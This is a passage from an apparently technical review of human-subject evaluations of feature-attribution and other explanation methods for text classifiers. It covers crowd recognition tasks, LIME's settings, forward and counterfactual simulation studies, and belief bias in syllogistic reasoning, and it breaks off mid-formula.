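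Workers saw only the selected words, with a dot in place of each hidden word, and chose a class or "I don't know". No worker saw the same text twice, so nobody could answer by remembering a version that showed more words. Five workers judged each version, and it counted as recognised only if the correct class got more votes than any other answer. If a negative review got two votes for "negative", two for "I don't know" and one for "positive", the tie counted as a failure.

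A method's final score is a weighted average of its accuracy at the five lengths. The weights favour the shorter displays, where guessing is harder:

$$s = \sum_k w_k\, p_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\bar{p}}{5\,\bar{p}_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the method's accuracy with $k$ words, $\bar{p}_k$ is the average accuracy of all methods (including random) with $k$ words, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all methods and word counts. On film reviews, the weights run from 0.235 for five words to 0.180 for 40. Workers using integrated gradients recognised 74%, 81%, 87%, 80% and 87% of the reviews as the number of words shown increased, which gives a score of 82.3.

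| Method | Film reviews, 5 words (%) | Film reviews, 40 words (%) | Film reviews, score | News, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 87 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Vanilla gradient | 75 | 85 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 84 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 78 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 67 | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 52 | 52.1 | 71.5 |
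| Random words | 25 | 54 | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 44 | 39.0 | 62.9 |

The top four methods did significantly better than random words on both datasets, but DeepLIFT, gradient times input and LIME did not. Integrated gradients came first on both, though its lead on film reviews is small. With 100 texts, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about four points, so the top three could easily change places if the experiment were repeated, but the gap between them and the bottom of the table is far too large for them to change places with the methods there.

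Random words did much better on news than on film reviews, even though workers had four classes to choose from instead of two. News items contain many words that reveal their topic. They are also short, so 40 words can be most of the text. This leaves a good method less room to improve on random words.

Lu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did best because it has two formal properties. It always gives some credit to an input that changes the output on its own, and it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Their suggestion doesn't fit the rest of the table very well. The vanilla gradient lacks the first property, yet came within three points of integrated gradients on film reviews. DeepLIFT lacks only the second and scored 26 points lower than the vanilla gradient.

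How each method combines the numbers in a word's embedding may matter more. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient times input could be the best method or no better than random, depending on this choice. Lu and colleagues don't state how they combined the numbers.

Lancers is based in Japan and the texts were in English, so some workers may have struggled with the language. To check the workers' answers, members of the researchers' lab judged 100 of the displays from each dataset. Their judgements of whether the class was recognisable matched the workers' for 86% of film displays and 93% of news displays. Poor English would probably lower all the scores without favouring one method.

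More fundamentally, the task doesn't test whether the highlighted words influenced the classifier. A program that marked "awful" and "wonderful" in every review, without running the classifier, would probably do very well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates two requirements: an explanation must be faithful, and its faithfulness must improve people's understanding. Deletion tests address the first requirement, but guessing the class from a few words shows only that those words are informative to a reader.

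### LIME causes most of the disagreement

Lu and colleagues did not calculate automatic scores for the explanations that their workers saw. They copied published scores from earlier studies. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which measure what happens when the highlighted words are deleted or kept on their own, come from Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, who also used a BERT classifier and film reviews. Six of the seven methods appear in both studies, along with random words. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

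$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between an entry's two ranks and $n$ is the number of entries.

| Method | Workers' score | Rank | Comprehensiveness | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 1 | 0.17 | 3 | 4 |
| Vanilla gradient | 79.5 | 2 | 0.11 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention | 78.5 | 3 | 0.28 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 4 | 0.06 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
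| Gradient × input | 52.1 | 5 | 0.06 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 6 | 0.04 | 7 | 1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 7 | 0.32 | 1 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 48.5, so the correlation is 1 − 291/336, or about 0.13. LIME accounts for 36 of that sum. Removing LIME and re-ranking the other six entries reduces the sum to 6.5 and raises the correlation to 1 − 39/210, or about 0.81. The tie between DeepLIFT and gradient times input hardly affects either correlation.

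The same thing happens with sufficiency, where the correlation is exactly zero with LIME included and 0.60 without it. This is more surprising because the sufficiency test is so similar to the workers' task. Both hide everything except the highlighted words, and they differ only in whether a classifier or a person is given those words.

A correlation of 0.81 over six entries is still weak evidence of agreement. About 4% of random orderings would match the workers' ranking at least that well. Choosing to leave out the worst-fitting method after seeing the results also makes the agreement look better than it is. But the calculation does show that the low overall correlation is a poor guide to how well the rankings agree on the other methods.

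### Why LIME might have failed

Pruthi and colleagues think LIME has an advantage on deletion tests because it learns from altered texts much like the ones those tests use. That could explain why LIME came first on those tests, but not why it did no better with people than random words did.

LIME's results might differ between the two studies because of its settings, such as the number of altered copies it makes of each text. Pruthi and colleagues made twice as many copies as the text had tokens, or 400 for a review of 200 tokens. Lu and colleagues used the Captum library with all its default settings. According to Captum's reference page, *Lime*, the default is 25 copies, which is far too few to estimate separate effects for 200 words.

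By default, LIME's linear model is also a lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets weak ones to zero. With a penalty of $\alpha$, the lasso in its usual form gives every word a score of zero unless the covariance between some word's presence and the classifier's output exceeds $\alpha$. The default penalty is 1.0, but a word's presence is either 0 or 1 and a probability lies between 0 and 1, so their covariance can't exceed 0.25. If the researchers' code passed probabilities to LIME, every word would have scored zero, and the "top" words would have depended on how the software breaks ties. If it passed the classifier's raw scores, which vary more widely, a few strong words could have received nonzero scores.

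The library's own tutorial, Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, uses very different settings. To explain one news item from the same collection, it makes 32,000 altered copies and lowers the penalty to 0.08.

The overlap between methods also points to a problem with the settings. LIME's top 40 words overlapped with every other method's by almost the same small amount (28% to 30%), as arbitrary picks would.

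Lu and colleagues also suggest that some methods did badly because they score embeddings instead of whole words. But integrated gradients scores embeddings too, and LIME normally works by removing whole words. LIME also did much better in another experiment with a similar guessing task. The simplest way to settle this would be to run the deletion tests on the same explanations the workers saw. If LIME's words failed those tests too, most of the disagreement between people and automatic measures would disappear.

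### Other automatic measures

Pruthi and colleagues prefer their own measure, which trains a second model, the student, to imitate the classifier. The student gets explanations during training but not during the test, so an explanation can't just reveal the answer. Attention and integrated gradients helped the students most, and LIME was among the least helpful. The student results that Lu and colleagues copied have a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the workers' scores over the same seven entries, including LIME.

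A similar measure from 2022, which also trains a student model, instead correlates negatively with the workers' ranking (−0.6). It ranked integrated gradients last of five methods, but the bottom three were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, so their order means little. Lu and colleagues also report complete agreement with three other measures, but those cover only two or three of the methods, and two rankings of two methods agree half the time by chance.

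Pruthi and colleagues then tested their approach on people. Thirty workers, divided into three groups, each saw 60 film reviews. Forty came with explanations, and the workers had to guess the classifier's output on the other 20. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier had got half of them wrong, which kept workers from succeeding just by judging the sentiment. Workers guessed correctly 75% of the time after seeing random explanations, 69% after attention and 68% after LIME. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with about ten people per group the study could have detected only very large ones.

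### When more words make people guess worse

Lu and colleagues noticed that workers sometimes judged a text correctly from a few words but wrongly when they saw more, which they call a flip. Workers judged one negative film review correctly from five words, including "problem", and from ten, but got it wrong with 20, 30 or 40. The researchers suspect that harmless words such as "well" and "movie" affected the workers' judgement.

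A single extra word can change the apparent meaning of a whole review. Images rarely behave this way. Once someone recognises a cat from a few pixels, showing more won't usually hide it.

Flips were common. On film reviews, they affected 18 of the 100 texts with all-layer attention, 28 with integrated gradients, 42 with random words and 54 with LIME. This range suggests that the explanation method matters a great deal, although Lu and colleagues attribute flips to the nature of words and not to the method. Workers recognised 52 reviews at every length with integrated gradients, but only four with LIME.

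Some flips must be due to chance, because each text had five verdicts, different workers judged the different lengths, and the lab members disagreed with the workers' verdict on 14% of film displays. But average accuracy across all methods on film reviews also rose from 53% with five highlighted words to 69% with 40, so someone designing a display needs to test the number of highlighted words along with the method.

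### Texts that the classifier got wrong

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues repeated the task with 100 misclassified texts from each dataset and another 400 workers. They again counted an answer as correct if it matched the gold label. These scores are hard to interpret because the gold label and the model's prediction always differ for misclassified texts, whereas they were the same in the main experiment.

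The Steve Martin review is negative, but a classifier called it positive. If an explanation shows "funniest" and "hilarious", workers will probably answer "positive", and the explanation scores zero even though they have understood the classifier's prediction. An explanation that shows "the" and "of" leads workers to answer "I don't know" and also scores zero. One that shows "disappointment" scores a point because it leads workers to answer "negative", the opposite of what the classifier predicted.

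When shown five words per news item, workers chose the gold label for 50 of the 100 texts with integrated gradients, compared with 15 with random words and between 18 and 29 with the other methods. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength, because the method may be highlighting important words that the model could learn to use. But words that point to the right answer would do little to help someone understand why the classifier made a mistake.

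The result also depends on which class the method was explaining. Gradient methods and LIME need a target class, and the study doesn't report whether this was the gold label or the classifier's prediction. If it was the gold label, integrated gradients worked as intended by finding evidence for the class that the classifier had rejected. If it was the prediction, the method often failed to convey that prediction. Attention weights would be the same for either target class.

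Low scores are just as ambiguous. Lu and colleagues take them as a sign that the explanations reveal the classifier's failure to pick out the right words, but the scores don't distinguish workers who chose the predicted class from workers who learned nothing. Counting how often workers chose the predicted class would resolve this, and the researchers have published the individual answers.

The random baseline shows that the misclassified news items were unusual. Averaged over the five lengths, workers recognised 65% of the correctly classified items from random words, but only 22% of the misclassified ones. The drop was much smaller for film reviews, from 43% to 39%. The news items may have been ambiguous, or some of their gold labels may have been wrong.

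### Written explanations and images

Automatic scores can also fail to predict human judgement when the explanations are full sentences. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another and write a reason for their answer. The usual automatic score, BLEU, measures how many word sequences the reason shares with one written by a person. Crowd workers rated seven models on 100 sentence pairs, giving 500 ratings per model on each question.

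The best model scored 29.0 BLEU and the worst 18.8, but workers did not rate the best model's explanations as correct significantly more often. The human-written explanations used as references for BLEU ranked in the lower half on every question. Similarity to those explanations is therefore unlikely to predict what raters prefer. The workers also only judged the explanations and did not have to use them.

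Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to decide whether an image classifier's label for a photo was right. Participants saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with three automatic scores for how well a heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object.

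The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. These correlations are across individual images, so they don't directly compare rankings of methods. The researchers also calculated them only for correctly classified photos, where participants were right whenever they accepted the label. People who could recognise the object themselves had little need for the heatmap. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021), an earlier image study that inspired the design of Lu and colleagues' study, did compare methods and also found that crowd results differed from automatic ones.

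More recent work extends the comparison to counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automatic scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings and that the correlations varied widely between datasets. Combining several scores did not reliably improve predictions of those ratings, and sometimes made them worse.

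## Does the best method depend on what people are asked to do?

At least one method's performance depends on the task. In the broadest comparison, LIME was the best of nine methods at showing people what a classifier had predicted, but it did no better than random words at helping them correct uncertain predictions. The best method for the other tasks is less clear, because most of the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance.

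### Nine methods and three tasks

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) used convolutional networks, which search a text for informative phrases of two to four words. One network labelled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The other sorted abstracts from arXiv, an online repository of scientific papers, into computer science, mathematics and physics.

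For the reviews, the researchers recruited 367 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and three of them answered each question. The abstracts required some scientific knowledge, so 121 graduates and postgraduate students answered those questions, one person per question. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, and the network had misclassified half of them.

A confident right answer earned the explanation method 1 point, and an unsure right answer earned it 0.5. Wrong answers lost it the same amounts. If every answer were confident, a score of 0.70 would mean that 85% were right.

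Two of the nine methods were baselines that picked words or phrases at random. LIME made 5,000 altered copies of each text and fitted a linear model to them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the predicted class's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. The researchers tested LRP and DeepLIFT with both single words and phrases, scoring each phrase by adding up its word scores.

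The researchers devised the last two methods themselves. Grad-CAM-Text multiplies how strongly the network detected each phrase by the gradient of the class score, ignoring negative gradients. The other method trains decision trees to imitate the network's final layers, then shows the phrases that a tree checked to reach its answer.

| Method | Choosing a model: reviews | Choosing a model: abstracts | Recognising a prediction: reviews | Recognising a prediction: abstracts | Uncertain predictions: reviews | Uncertain predictions: abstracts |
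|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (words) | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| LRP (phrases) | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LRP (words) | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
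| DeepLIFT (words) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

### Choosing the better model

In the first task, model selection, participants saw the same text twice, once with highlights from a good network and once with highlights from a worse one, and chose the network they expected to perform better. Both networks had predicted the same class, so participants could compare them only by their highlights. For the reviews, the worse network had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight. For the abstracts, it had trained on narrow topics, such as quantum physics instead of physics as a whole.

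On reviews, no method helped. Grad-CAM-Text scored highest, at 0.07, but this was not significantly different from the score for random words. The three workers who answered each question agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Workers may have struggled because an undertrained network can rely on sensible words but weigh them badly, which a few highlights would not show.

On abstracts, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT helped a little when both networks were right, scoring 0.24 and 0.22. When both networks were wrong, these scores fell to −0.01 and −0.10, and no method was clearly better than the others.

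Some of the participants' preferences had little to do with the networks. When two explanations seemed equally sensible, people favoured the one with more highlighted text. This probably hurt the decision trees, because the tree for the better network usually highlighted less. Participants also reported marking down highlights that cut awkwardly across a sentence.

### Recognising a prediction

In the second task, participants saw only the three words or phrases that most supported the network's prediction, and guessed the text's class. All these predictions had been made with more than 90% confidence. A guess counted as right if it matched the prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. That makes the results for misclassified texts easier to interpret than those of Lu and colleagues, who scored such guesses against the gold label.

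LIME scored about 0.7 on both datasets. On abstracts, it scored significantly higher than every other method, but on reviews its lead over the next two methods, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees, was not significant.

LIME also did best overall on misclassified texts, scoring 0.64 on both datasets. Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.66 on misclassified reviews but 0.41 on misclassified abstracts, and the decision trees scored 0.59 and 0.32. On misclassified reviews, all versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored between −0.01 and 0.08, no better than the random baselines. The words they highlighted helped people tell which class the network had predicted to some extent when it was right, but hardly at all when it was wrong.

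Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did well because it finds words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class. If the network is accurate, these words will usually be related to that class. LRP and DeepLIFT were worse at separating the predicted class from the others.

LIME's result is more impressive because it used three single words, while the phrase methods could show up to twelve. Extra words helped a lot. On abstracts, random phrases scored 0.29, compared with 0.07 for random words and 0.26 for the single words chosen by LRP and DeepLIFT.

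The task measures how well an explanation communicates a prediction, and LIME's explanations did this very well. As in the 2024 experiment, a high score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

### Correcting uncertain predictions

For the third task, the researchers chose texts on which the network gave its predicted class a probability below 70%. Participants saw the predicted class, the probability of every class, three pieces of evidence for the prediction and three against it. They then guessed the gold label, again without seeing the text.

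Half the predictions were wrong, so a participant who confidently accepted all of them would score 1 on half the texts and −1 on the other half, averaging zero. Many participants seem to have done something like this. When the explanations were random words from the reviews, they scored 0.53 where the network was right and −0.43 where it was wrong. An explanation could score well only if it led people to reject wrong predictions without also rejecting right ones.

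The phrase version of LRP was the steadiest method, scoring 0.08 on reviews and 0.17 on abstracts. Decision trees were slightly better on reviews (0.10) but worst on abstracts (−0.11), where their explanations averaged fewer than two phrases.

LRP sometimes helped people because its evidence was unconvincing. For one computer science abstract, the network assigned a probability of 0.48 to physics and only 0.07 to computer science. LRP's evidence for physics included the machine learning phrases "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", and the participant confidently chose computer science.

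LIME's ability to find persuasive words may have hurt its results here. It found good evidence on both sides, which left people undecided, and it showed single words without their context. In one review, a customer complained that the handles of a kitchen tool "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence that the review was positive.

### Why did LIME come first in 2019 and last in 2024?

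LIME's success at conveying predictions is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Lu and colleagues, where it came last on both datasets. The two tasks were very similar, since people in both saw a few words and guessed the class. On news items, the 2024 workers recognised only 33% of texts from LIME's top five words, compared with 46% from five random words.

One possible cause is the type of model. Lu and colleagues explained BERT, which is larger than the convolutional networks of 2019 and may be harder for LIME to approximate with a linear model. But LIME can work well on BERT. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted special tokens in some of the training texts and let those tokens determine the label. Classifiers trained on this data were nearly always right on test texts containing the tokens, while classifiers trained on the original data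 did no better than guessing. This showed that the first group relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful explanation should rank those tokens highest.

For BERT on film reviews, LIME with 3,000 altered copies ranked a single planted token first 99% of the time. When the label depended on two tokens together, 71% to 77% of LIME's top two tokens were correct. Atanasova and colleagues also found that LIME had the best average over their five properties for BERT on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Its average was 0.809 there and 0.604 on long film reviews, still above the 0.517 for random scores. Model type alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 2024 result.

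The number of altered copies differed far more between the studies. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000, while Lu and colleagues kept Captum's default of 25. Bastings and colleagues found that the number matters most for longer texts and more complex shortcuts. For BERT on film reviews, when the label depended on the order of two tokens, LIME's precision was 0.71 with 3,000 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.44 with 100. They did not test as few as 25.

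Also, Captum's lasso can normally give nonzero coefficients to at most 25 features when it is fitted to 25 copies. If each word is one feature, at least 15 of the 40 words in the longest displays would have had coefficients of zero, and so no basis for being shown.

Captum's other defaults could have made things worse, but their effect is uncertain because Lu and colleagues don't state which version they used. What seems to be an older Captum reference page lists a penalty of 1.0, which could have set every coefficient to zero. The source code of a different version has a much weaker penalty of 0.01.

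The source code also treats each number in the input as a separate feature unless the user groups the numbers. If the researchers applied LIME to BERT's embeddings without grouping, it had to score 768 features for each token from only 25 copies. If they applied it to the list of token codes, it had to score only one feature for each token.

DIANNA and ELI5, two other libraries that offer LIME for text, both make 5,000 copies by default. Two studies can therefore both report using LIME with default settings even though one made 200 times as many copies as the other.

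The small number of copies is probably the main reason LIME came last, but the studies also differed in their texts and in how many words they showed. Repeating the 2024 experiment with 5,000 copies and no other change would test this explanation. Until someone does, the result is only weak evidence against LIME itself, but it is a good reason to check LIME's settings before using it.

### Learning to predict a model

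In all three 2019 tasks, people judged the same text that the explanation described. An explanation could also teach people how a model behaves, so that they can predict its output on other inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this in person with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students took two tests, and the 39 tests produced 2,166 responses.

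One model labelled short film-review excerpts as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used tabular data (records with a fixed set of fields) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time.

The study compared five methods:

- **LIME** showed the five most important features with their weights.
- **Anchor** gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction would very probably stay the same.
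- **Decision boundary** edited the input step by step until the prediction changed.
- **Prototype** showed the most similar known example, along with the features that made it similar.
- **Composite** combined the other four.

The prototype method differs from the others because it is itself a classifier. A neural network $g$ turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score for class $c$ depends on the closest prototype $p_k$ in that class's set $P_c$:

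$$f(x)_c = \max_{p_k \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p_k \rVert^2}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone who wants these explanations has to replace their existing model with this one. In this study, doing so lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.3 percentage points on text and 1.6 on tabular data.

Hase and Bansal ran a forward-prediction test in four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples with their gold labels and the model's predictions.
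2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The students never saw an explanation for an input whose output they had to predict, since some explanations would have given away the answer.

The other test was counterfactual simulation, in which people predict a model's output for an edited version of an input. Students saw the original input, its gold label, the model's prediction and the edited input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking people to make an edit that would change the output. Hase and Bansal instead generated the edits with software, which made it easier to collect many answers but often produced odd sentences.

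They also balanced the items. In the forward test, the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always guessed the gold label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction, so a student who always repeated the original output would also score 50%.

Before seeing explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on text and 71% on tabular data. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

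| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward prediction | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
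| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only LIME's gain on tabular data and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual simulation are statistically significant. No method produced a significant gain on text, but the intervals are so wide that the true gain there could be ten points for every method.

Tabular data may suit LIME better because a field such as a person's age has a clear meaning by itself, while the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. The prototype method may have done better in counterfactual simulation because students could see the explanation and the edited input side by side. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

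No group in the study went through both rounds without explanations, so some of the gains could come from practice or from seeing the same inputs twice. This affects the estimated benefit of each method more than the comparison between methods, because every group had the same chance to practise.

### When a word changes

The model labelled the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An edited version replaced "sucks" with the similar word "bothers" and made some smaller changes, but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME's explanation of the original gave those two words positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative weight, so a reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive, as it did. Of the six answers from the LIME and prototype groups, three were right before seeing the explanations and five were right afterwards.

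The model also gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had given all its chosen words tiny weights, so people had no reason to expect that changing three of them would affect the prediction. Anchor's rule required the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited text. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after people saw the explanations.

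Anchor's rule gave a condition that was enough to keep the prediction positive. To predict the effect of an edit, a reader also needs to know which words are necessary for that prediction.

Researchers have since applied counterfactual simulation to language models that explain their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures an explanation's generality, meaning whether it lets a person infer the model's answers to other inputs, and its precision, meaning whether those inferences are right. Suppose a model says it labeled a review positive because the review praised the acting. A reader might then expect a positive label for a second review that praises the acting but attacks the plot. If the model labels that review negative, the explanation has led to a wrong prediction, which lowers its precision.

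Free text has too many possible outputs for a person to predict the exact one. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore lets the reader expect a range of outputs, and estimates whether the real output falls within it by checking for individual pieces of information. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) returns to Hase and Bansal's comparison of predictions before and after explanations, with both people and language models making the predictions.

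### Ratings did not predict usefulness

Asking people which explanations they find good would take much less effort than testing what they have learned. Hase and Bansal did both. Students rated explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the system "thought what it did", and were told to ignore whether the prediction was correct.

LIME got the highest average rating on both text (4.78) and tabular data (5.36), but while it improved accuracy by a large amount on tabular data, it did so by only one point on text. The composite method had the second-highest rating on tabular data (5.10), but improved accuracy there by just 0.33 points. The prototype method had the lowest rating on tabular data (4.20), although it was the only method with a significant gain in counterfactual simulation.

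The researchers also checked the individual answers in the counterfactual test. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so neither result is distinguishable from no relationship.

Hase and Bansal note that their results do not rule out a relationship. If the true effect were near the top of these ranges, the difference between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6 could mean around 20 points of accuracy, which would make ratings quite informative. But this evidence does not justify choosing a method by its ratings, especially since students gave high ratings to a combined explanation that had little measurable effect.

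### Which differences are larger than chance?

A significant gain for one method and none for another doesn't mean that the first method is better. On tabular data, LIME improved accuracy by 11.25 points and the composite method by 0.33, a gap of 10.92. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for the gap is

$$\sqrt{8.83^2 + 10.30^2} \approx 13.6$$

so even the largest difference between methods on tabular data could be chance. No other pair of methods differs significantly in any column of the results.

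The differences between tasks are also within the margin of error. LIME's gain was about 10.3 points larger on tabular data than on text, with a margin of 13.0. The prototype method did 12.2 points better in counterfactual simulation than in forward prediction, with a margin of about 12.9. The second difference is close to its margin, but Hase and Bansal tested 20 combinations, and at the usual threshold one in 20 would, on average, appear significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Neither of their two significant gains would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

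Their study is therefore good evidence that large improvements are uncommon, but it can't rank the methods. They would have needed about seven times as many students and items to measure the difference between two methods to within five points.

The 2019 study does contain a difference too large to be chance. LIME beat the phrase version of LRP by 0.43 on reviews and 0.26 on abstracts when people had to recognise a prediction, but it lost this lead on both datasets when they had to correct uncertain predictions.

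The evidence that LRP beats LIME on uncertain predictions is much weaker. LRP led by 0.06 on reviews and 0.19 on abstracts, and LIME was not significantly worse than the best method on either dataset. There is good reason to choose LIME over LRP for conveying a network's predictions, but only a weak reason to choose LRP over LIME for help with uncertain cases.

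## How can people's prior beliefs distort a test of explanations?

People can often predict a classifier's output without using the explanation, because they expect the classifier to give the answer they would give. If it usually does, an explanation method can score well without changing that expectation, while a method that gets people to look at the evidence may score worse. Prior beliefs can also affect how people read the explanation, since people may rate a word as important to the model because it seems important to them.

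### Logic against belief

Psychologists have studied belief bias mostly with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. In a classic experiment from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked 24 students whether conclusions followed logically from short passages.

One pair of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be, but this valid conclusion is hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is invalid, even though people know it is true, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

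Averaged over four topics, the students accepted 46% of the valid but unbelievable conclusions and 92% of the invalid but believable ones. The pattern was similar in two more experiments, with 64 and 32 students. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted as valid.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
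| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief led to the same answer, but only 27% of the time when they conflicted. If Evans and colleagues had used only problems where the two agreed, the students would have seemed to reason almost perfectly. A test of explanations has the same weakness if the classifier labelled most of the texts correctly, because participants who answer from their own reading of a text will usually match the classifier.

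Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues told students to assume that the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from it. The students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions. Participants in forward-prediction tests receive a similar instruction, to predict the model's output whether or not it is correct, and some probably find it just as hard to follow.

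In the second experiment, 48 of the students also explained their answers. When the conclusion was valid but unbelievable, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises accepted it, compared with five of the other 23. Students who used the premises could apparently overcome their beliefs, but some may have decided first and justified their answers afterwards. For the same reason, participants' reports of whether they used an explanation are unreliable.

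### Does time pressure make it worse?

People who had to judge syllogisms within ten seconds relied more on their beliefs and gave fewer logically correct answers. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) see this as a warning for studies that use crowd workers, who earn more per hour if they work quickly. They add that people rely more on their beliefs when the material is neutral, like the Wikipedia passages in many NLP datasets, than when it is threatening or offensive.

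Giving participants more time is sensible, but researchers can't count on it to remove belief bias. The usual explanation of the bias is that belief supplies a quick answer, which slower reasoning may then correct, but the evidence for this is mixed. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite research in which showing problems for a shorter time did not increase belief bias, and other work suggesting that extra time may increase it. For moderately complex problems, *When fast logic meets slow belief* reports that validity interfered with judgements of believability as much as believability interfered with judgements of validity, which would be surprising if logic always came later.

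### Worse reasoning, or a greater readiness to agree?

In the first 1983 experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether they were valid or not. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 38 percentage points more often when they were valid. Many psychologists inferred that people reason better about conclusions they doubt, perhaps because they accept conclusions they agree with without checking them.

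Dube, Rotello and Heit disputed this in 2010. They argued that belief affects only how readily people say "valid", and not how well they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Their case rests on signal detection theory, which treats each argument as having a strength that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose that strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean $\mu$ is 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones. A person says "valid" when the strength exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

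$$P(\text{"valid"}) = \Phi(\mu - \tau)$$

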